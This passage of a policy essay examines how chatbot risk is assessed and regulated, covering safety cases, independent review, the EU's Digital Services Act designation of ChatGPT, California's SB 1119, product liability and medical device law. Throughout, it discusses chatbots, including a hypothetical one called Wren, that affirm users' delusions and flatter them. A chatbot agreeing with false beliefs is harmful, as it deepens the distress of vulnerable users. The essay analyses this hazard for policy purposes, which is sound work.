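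A neatly presented argument can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use the word "assured" for systems whose harmful failures are very rare, for example no more than one in a million uses. To show that rate by testing alone, a company would need about three million independent trials without a failure. Engineers in other industries supplement testing with an understanding of how the system works internally, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI at present.

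They recommend relying as little as possible on the AI and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can verify. Wren's classifier only partly follows this advice, since it is also an AI model. Ordinary software that deletes every saved note after seven days would be much easier to check. It wouldn't stop the man from telling his story again, and it would inconvenience everyone else, but the company could make a far stronger claim about what the software does.

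*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that seemingly objective assessments of AI risk reflect people's choices about which harms to name, measure and address. It adds that treating risk as a technical problem favours technical fixes over rights, accountability and remedies for the people harmed. A safety case can make some of these choices visible, because its author has to state whose risk the claim covers and show which parts of the argument lack evidence. However, even a sound safety case does not compensate people who are harmed, for example by losing their jobs.

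### What independence would require

The company has to write the safety case because it knows the product best, but it shouldn't be the only judge. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Internal reviewers can catch many mistakes, but they work to the company's deadlines and may overlook the same risks it does, as when X left Grok out of its own risk reports.

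To assess the delusion hazard, an independent reviewer first needs access to the finished product with memory turned on, the previous version for comparison, the hazard log, and a sample of real conversations with names removed. The reviewer should also be able to question staff in private. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which tested ChatGPT from outside, couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing.

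In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would use this kind of inside access to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes cooling-off periods and rules for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently within a scope agreed with OpenAI, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

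Some limits on publication are reasonable, since a report could expose users' conversations or teach people how to get past a safeguard. The reviewer should still be free to publish the conclusion, state how much the company removed, and name anything the company refused to show. The agreed scope matters just as much, because a review limited to cyberattacks would tell the public nothing about delusions, even if the reviewer could publish all of it. Reviewing the risk of delusions would also require clinical expertise.

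Independent funding is harder to arrange. If a company chooses its reviewer and pays for each report, a reviewer who writes a harsh report could lose the next contract. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign the reviewers. Company money doesn't always make reviewers lenient, since Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "unacceptable" despite such funding, but readers should at least know about it. Calling a reviewer independent doesn't guarantee a sound review either, since the Nimrod's flawed safety case had an independent adviser.

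The reviewer's findings also need to have consequences. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that this arrangement does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The gaps they identified included the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

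An outside reviewer with an unlimited veto might be too cautious, because people would blame the reviewer for a death but rarely for a helpful product that never appeared. Shutting down a chatbot can also hurt people who depend on it. Narrower powers would reduce both problems. For example, Wren's reviewer could block a new feature for 30 days while the company answers a specific objection, with an appeal to a body independent of both. For a feature already in use, the reviewer could order the company to turn off memory for flagged users and leave the rest of Wren running.

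## What the law requires

The law doesn't require Wren's maker to let an outside reviewer block a new feature. The company's legal duties depend largely on whether the law treats a chatbot as an online service, a consumer product or a medical device. Each category has its own process for managing risk, and lawmakers designed most of these processes for things other than chatbots. A chatbot can fall into more than one category, or into none.

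### Online service: ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot designated under the Act, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT. The Commission is also investigating X over Grok under the same Act.

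OpenAI must now assess ChatGPT's systemic risks every year and take measures to reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists the spread of illegal content and risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also undergo an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), it must separately assess any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks before adding it. A large change to ChatGPT's memory might count as such a function.

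The delusion hazard could count as a risk to mental well-being, but OpenAI would first have to decide whether harm to a few hundred people a year is "systemic". The better argument is that it is, because the harm comes from the design of the service and can recur wherever people use it, though OpenAI could argue that the harm is too rare. The Act requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, but it sets no level of acceptable risk and leaves the company to propose what that standard means.

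The European Commission, which sent the notifications, states that the services have four months from notification to meet these duties, "i.e. by January 2027". OpenAI therefore still had some weeks left in early December 2026. Stanciuc's article instead gives the end of November in its summary, though its text also says four months, and PPC Land gives the end of December.

#### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

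The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions and can also search the web. Suppose the man with the headlights uses ChatGPT. It acts as a search engine if he asks it to find other people who have seen such signals. When he asks for a table of times and number plates, it probably doesn't search the web, although it affirms his delusion by answering requests like this.

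Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million figure covers only users of the search function, who are part of ChatGPT's European audience. They suggest that chat could count as one of the "related systems" that OpenAI must assess along with its search engine. They argue that even if it doesn't, the assessment should examine how OpenAI designs and trains the model, because this affects the answers search users receive. The second argument would help the man less, since an assessment of search answers could leave out two months of conversation without a search.

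For safety, it makes more sense to read the law as covering all of ChatGPT and not only its search function, because the same model and memory serve both search and private chat. An assessment limited to search would repeat X's mistake of leaving Grok out. OpenAI could argue that a private chat is more like a messaging service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messages. Neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question.

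The category also depends on where a company puts its chatbot. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The law firm Burges Salmon expects makers of other assistants with web search to study the decision closely. A companion chatbot that never searches the web could stay outside this category however risky it is. Wren, which has far fewer than 45 million users in Ireland, could also stay outside it.

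Enforcement is slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, according to PPC Land. At that pace, a first decision on ChatGPT would come in about August 2028, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

### Children's safety: California's SB 1119

California has regulated chatbots by the age of the user. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots used by children under 18. It defines companion chatbots broadly, as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. The trade group TechNet argued that this definition includes general-purpose assistants, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

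The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's lead author, Senator Steve Padilla, attributes Raine's death to coaching by ChatGPT. The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills to protect children from technology, according to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026).

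The final text of SB 1119 is weaker than the version legislators considered in April. The table draws on the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* and the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | April 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| When the company assesses risk | Every year | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, from 1 July 2027 |
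| What the assessment contains | The likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities, data from actual use, and research | A summary of the results of any evaluation of each harm, and a high-level description of the method |
| Independent audit | Every year | By 1 January 2029 or before a chatbot's first release, whichever is later; then every two years, and before a substantial change that raises the risk to children |
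| Attorney General's annual public report | Yes | No |

#### What the assessment has to show

Tying the assessment to changes in the product is an improvement, because a yearly assessment could miss an update released a week later. Dropping the likelihood of harm from the assessment is a serious loss. The signed law requires evaluation results, so a company could meet much of this requirement with test scores like those OpenAI published in October 2025. A company that relied only on public benchmarks would have to explain why.

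The change has some justification, because nobody knows how often a chatbot's affirmation leads to serious harm, and a company forced to give a figure might invent one. But the legislature could have asked companies for a range and the reasons for it.

According to bill summaries reproduced by CalMatters (2026), a later draft required companies to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor. The signed law also omits this requirement, which was the closest the bill came to an acceptance criterion. It instead requires a company to take measures that "reasonably mitigate" any risk to children that its assessment identifies, so a company that assesses risks less thoroughly may have fewer to mitigate.

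The law recognises four kinds of harm: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and foreseeable psychological harm "to a reasonable child", highly offensive invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. The psychological test could exclude the children most at risk. If a chatbot agreed that their neighbours' headlights were strange, most 15-year-olds would not develop a delusion, so a company might argue that a reasonable child would not be harmed. A court could instead apply the test to a child of similar age and circumstances. The reasonable-child condition does not apply to physical harm, so an injury that resulted from the delusion could still count.

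#### Limits on the product

Some of the law's requirements address the delusion hazard more directly than the assessment does. By default, a child can use a chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Notifications and memory between conversations are also off by default, and only a parent can change these settings. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company may turn memory on by default if effective controls prevent memory from weakening the safety measures. The law gives the example of a control that stops memory from reinforcing earlier conversations on high-risk topics, which is similar to Wren's rule against storing accusations.

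Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, or using excessive flattery. The list doesn't include agreeing with a false belief, and a chatbot can help a teenager record number plates without flattering them. These requirements do little to protect the man with the headlights because he is an adult, although a company that doesn't determine users' ages has to apply the child protections to everyone.

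#### Audits, penalties and publication

The audit examines whether the company set and followed policies to comply with the law. The report also describes the measures the company took against harm and how it tested them. But an auditor can find that a company followed its policies without judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The law contains two versions of the audit section, and the shorter one applies if another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Ramos reports that Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, so the shorter version should apply. It omits the longer version's detailed rules on independence and the auditor's certification under penalty of perjury, presumably because AB 1405 sets standards for auditors.

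Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue have to assess and reduce the risks, but they are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption will probably cover many makers of companion chatbots, though Liao and colleagues found that the companions they tested responded worse in a suicidal crisis than most general-purpose assistants.

The public gets a child safety policy and a high-level summary of each audit. The Attorney General can request the full audit report for cause but has to keep it confidential. Nothing requires a company to publish the risk assessment.

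Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation that affected 2,000 children could cost up to $10 million. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because a company broke certain rules, including those on crisis response, default settings and harmful replies, but they can't sue over a company's failure to carry out a risk assessment.

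#### Who supported it

OpenAI supported the final bill, including the audits. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, argued that teenagers could benefit from AI without sacrificing safety. In its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), OpenAI defended memory as a way to recognise worrying patterns and support learning. Both uses are real, but a company can keep notes for safety without using memory to personalise replies, as OpenAI already does with its safety summaries. The law's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe.

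Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that Altman tried to speak to the governor in the week before the vote, and that late amendments narrowed families' right to sue. It isn't clear whether Altman influenced the amendments. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week.

Child-safety groups mostly supported the bill, but several wanted it to be stronger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Common Sense Media among the supporters. Earlier in the year, that group and OpenAI had worked on a ballot measure, which they put on hold after other campaigners criticised it. Children Now and Encode supported the July version of SB 1119 but asked for more. The Children's Advocacy Institute would support it only with amendments. To meet such requests, the committee suggested a clear ban on simulated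 intimacy and friendship. Raine's parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups opposed the earlier versions unless legislators amended them. They objected that chatbot operators would in effect have to foresee and prevent all future harms, that "severe" emotional harm was too subjective, and that the EU's audits had cost companies millions. They also warned that publishing risk assessments would discourage candour, because lawyers could use them in court. The final law addresses several of these objections. The concern about candour has some merit, but parents would have learned much more from a published summary of the hazards and the reasons for accepting them than they will from a child safety policy.

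### Product: toys, browsers and liability

In the EU, a chatbot is also a consumer product. Commission guidance includes chatbots under the General Product Safety Regulation, which requires manufacturers to analyse a product's risks and have technical documentation before selling it. Wren's maker must do this because Wren has users in Ireland, however few. It doesn't need approval to release Wren, but the authorities can order a dangerous product off the market.

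UK product law covers tangible items, so it applies to a teddy bear with a chatbot inside but not to the same chatbot in a browser. Wren is an app and a website, so it is not covered, except in Northern Ireland, which follows the EU's product safety rules. The UK's Online Safety Act can apply to a chatbot that searches the web, but its duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, so it would do little to protect an adult with a delusion.

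The distinction made sense when products injured people through fire, sharp edges or electric shocks, but it makes little sense when the hazard comes from the conversation. Toys might deserve stricter rules because young children trust them, but that doesn't justify leaving people who use a chatbot in a browser unprotected.

#### A licence or a self-declaration

In November 2026, British MPs called for testing before release. Such a requirement could mean very different things, depending on who decides whether the product has passed. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the UK sends its evidence to the medicines regulator, which can refuse a licence. The maker of an air fryer does its own assessment, compiles a technical file and signs a declaration that the air fryer meets the rules. No official has to see the file before it goes on sale.

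Under the air fryer model, Wren's maker would test Wren 3.4 and approve its own results. Under the medicine model, a regulator would read the safety case and could reject its claim about residual risk because the evidence doesn't support it. A licence would therefore provide independent verification and a power to stop a release, which are two of the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified.

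A chatbot, unlike a medicine, may change every few weeks, so a licence review lasting months would delay improvements as well as dangerous releases. American regulators partly solve this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers agree certain future changes with them in advance. For chatbots, it would probably be best to require a licence only for features with serious and poorly understood risks, such as long-term memory for teenagers, and accept a self-declaration for the rest.

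#### Who pays when someone is harmed

Product safety rules apply before anyone is hurt, and product liability law determines who pays afterwards. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless.

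Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. A psychotic crisis would count, but a few months of undiagnosed fear probably wouldn't. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

It is unclear whether a chatbot's reply is part of the product. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. A company could argue that a harmful reply is information. The injured person could answer that, whatever any one reply says, the software is defective because it keeps agreeing with a deluded user. The second argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet decided.

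Causation would be harder to prove. In the earlier example, 21 users came to serious harm after the assistant affirmed their beliefs, but 14 of them would have come to harm anyway. The chance that the affirmation harmed any given one of the 21 is therefore one in three. A court that had only these figures and asked whether causation was more likely than not would reject all 21 claims, although the company had caused seven of the injuries. The conversations might show whose condition worsened after the assistant agreed. The directive also lets courts presume a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the link is likely.

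The directive gives companies a reason to keep good records, because a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't. A hazard log might show that the company knew about a danger, as the California Chamber of Commerce fears, but having no log could put it in a worse legal position.

In Florida, the family of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI after he died by suicide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the judge rejected the company's free speech defence and let the case proceed under product liability law. The parties then settled, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot was defective. A New Jersey bill proposes strict liability, under which an injured person would not have to prove carelessness but would normally still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm.

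The same committee's analysis reproduces demands from a letter that 42 state attorneys general sent to AI companies. The attorneys general asked the companies to test for "sycophantic and delusional outputs" before release, establish a recall procedure, name executives responsible for these outputs, and separate decisions about revenue from decisions about safety. The demands resemble the product safety process and concern adults as well as children, but they don't have the force of a statute.

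### Medical device: what the maker intends

In the EU and the UK, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating an illness. Regulators judge the intended purpose mainly from the label, the instructions and the advertising. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence and a risk management process, for which ISO 14971 is the usual standard. An outside body must also check all but the lowest-risk devices before they go on sale.

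Suppose two companies each build a chatbot on the same model, and 400,000 people a week talk to each chatbot about depression. One company has run a clinical trial and advertises its chatbot as a treatment. The other has not run a trial, and its terms say the chatbot is not a therapist. The first chatbot is a medical device and the second probably isn't, so the company with better evidence faces stricter rules.

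There are good reasons to start from the maker's intention when deciding whether a product is a medical device. People also look up symptoms on search engines and write about their depression in notebooks, but it would be unreasonable to regulate notebooks as medical devices. If use alone decided this, a company might find out that it was selling an unapproved device only after enough users had changed their habits. It might then block conversations about mental health, including helpful ones.

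But a company chooses the chatbot's sympathetic voice, its memory and the replies that training rewards, as well as the wording of the disclaimer. A fair test is whether the chatbot behaves as the disclaimer describes. Wren's disclaimer is accurate if Wren listens, gives general information and suggests human help, but false if reviewers read 1,000 conversations about depression and find that Wren named a disorder or advised on medication in 300 of them. Regulators should then go by what Wren does.

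SB 1119 takes this approach for children. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child, unless they designed it for that purpose and the US Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. This requirement applies even if the chatbot gives a disclaimer. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the rule doesn't clearly separate treatment from ordinary wellness suggestions. The distinction is difficult, but companies can reduce the difficulty by publishing examples of what their chatbot may and may not do.

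Even an accurate disclaimer can let a company avoid studying the use it disclaims. ISO 14971 would require the company to consider foreseeable misuse, such as people using the chatbot for therapy, but the company doesn't have to follow that process if the disclaimer keeps the chatbot from being a medical device. EU product safety law partly closes this gap because it covers foreseeable use, but UK product law doesn't cover an app. The company can defensibly rely on a disclaimer to avoid having to prove that Wren can treat depression, but it should still assess what happens to the 400,000 people who use it as though it could.

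### The requirements compared

| Legal category | Who assesses the risk | Who checks | What is published | Which harms count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large online service (EU) | The company, every year and before critical new functions | An independent auditor every year, and the European Commission | Reports on the risks, the measures and the audit, with redactions | Systemic risks, including to minors and to mental well-being |
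| Companion chatbot used by children (California) | The company, before a new or substantially modified release | An independent auditor every two years for large companies; the Attorney General for cause | A child safety policy and an audit summary | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm; privacy invasions; discrimination |
| Consumer product (EU) | The manufacturer, before sale | National authorities, mostly after sale | Alerts and recalls for dangerous products | Harm to health and safety, including mental health |
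| Consumer product (UK) | The manufacturer, if the item is tangible | Authorities, mostly after sale | Recalls of dangerous products | Harm to health and safety |
| Product liability (EU) | Nobody in advance | A court, after an injury | The judgment, unless the parties settle | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data |
| Medical device (EU and UK) | The manufacturer, throughout the product's life | An outside body for all but the lowest-risk devices, and the regulator | Registration details and safety notices, but rarely the risk file | Harm to patients, users and others |
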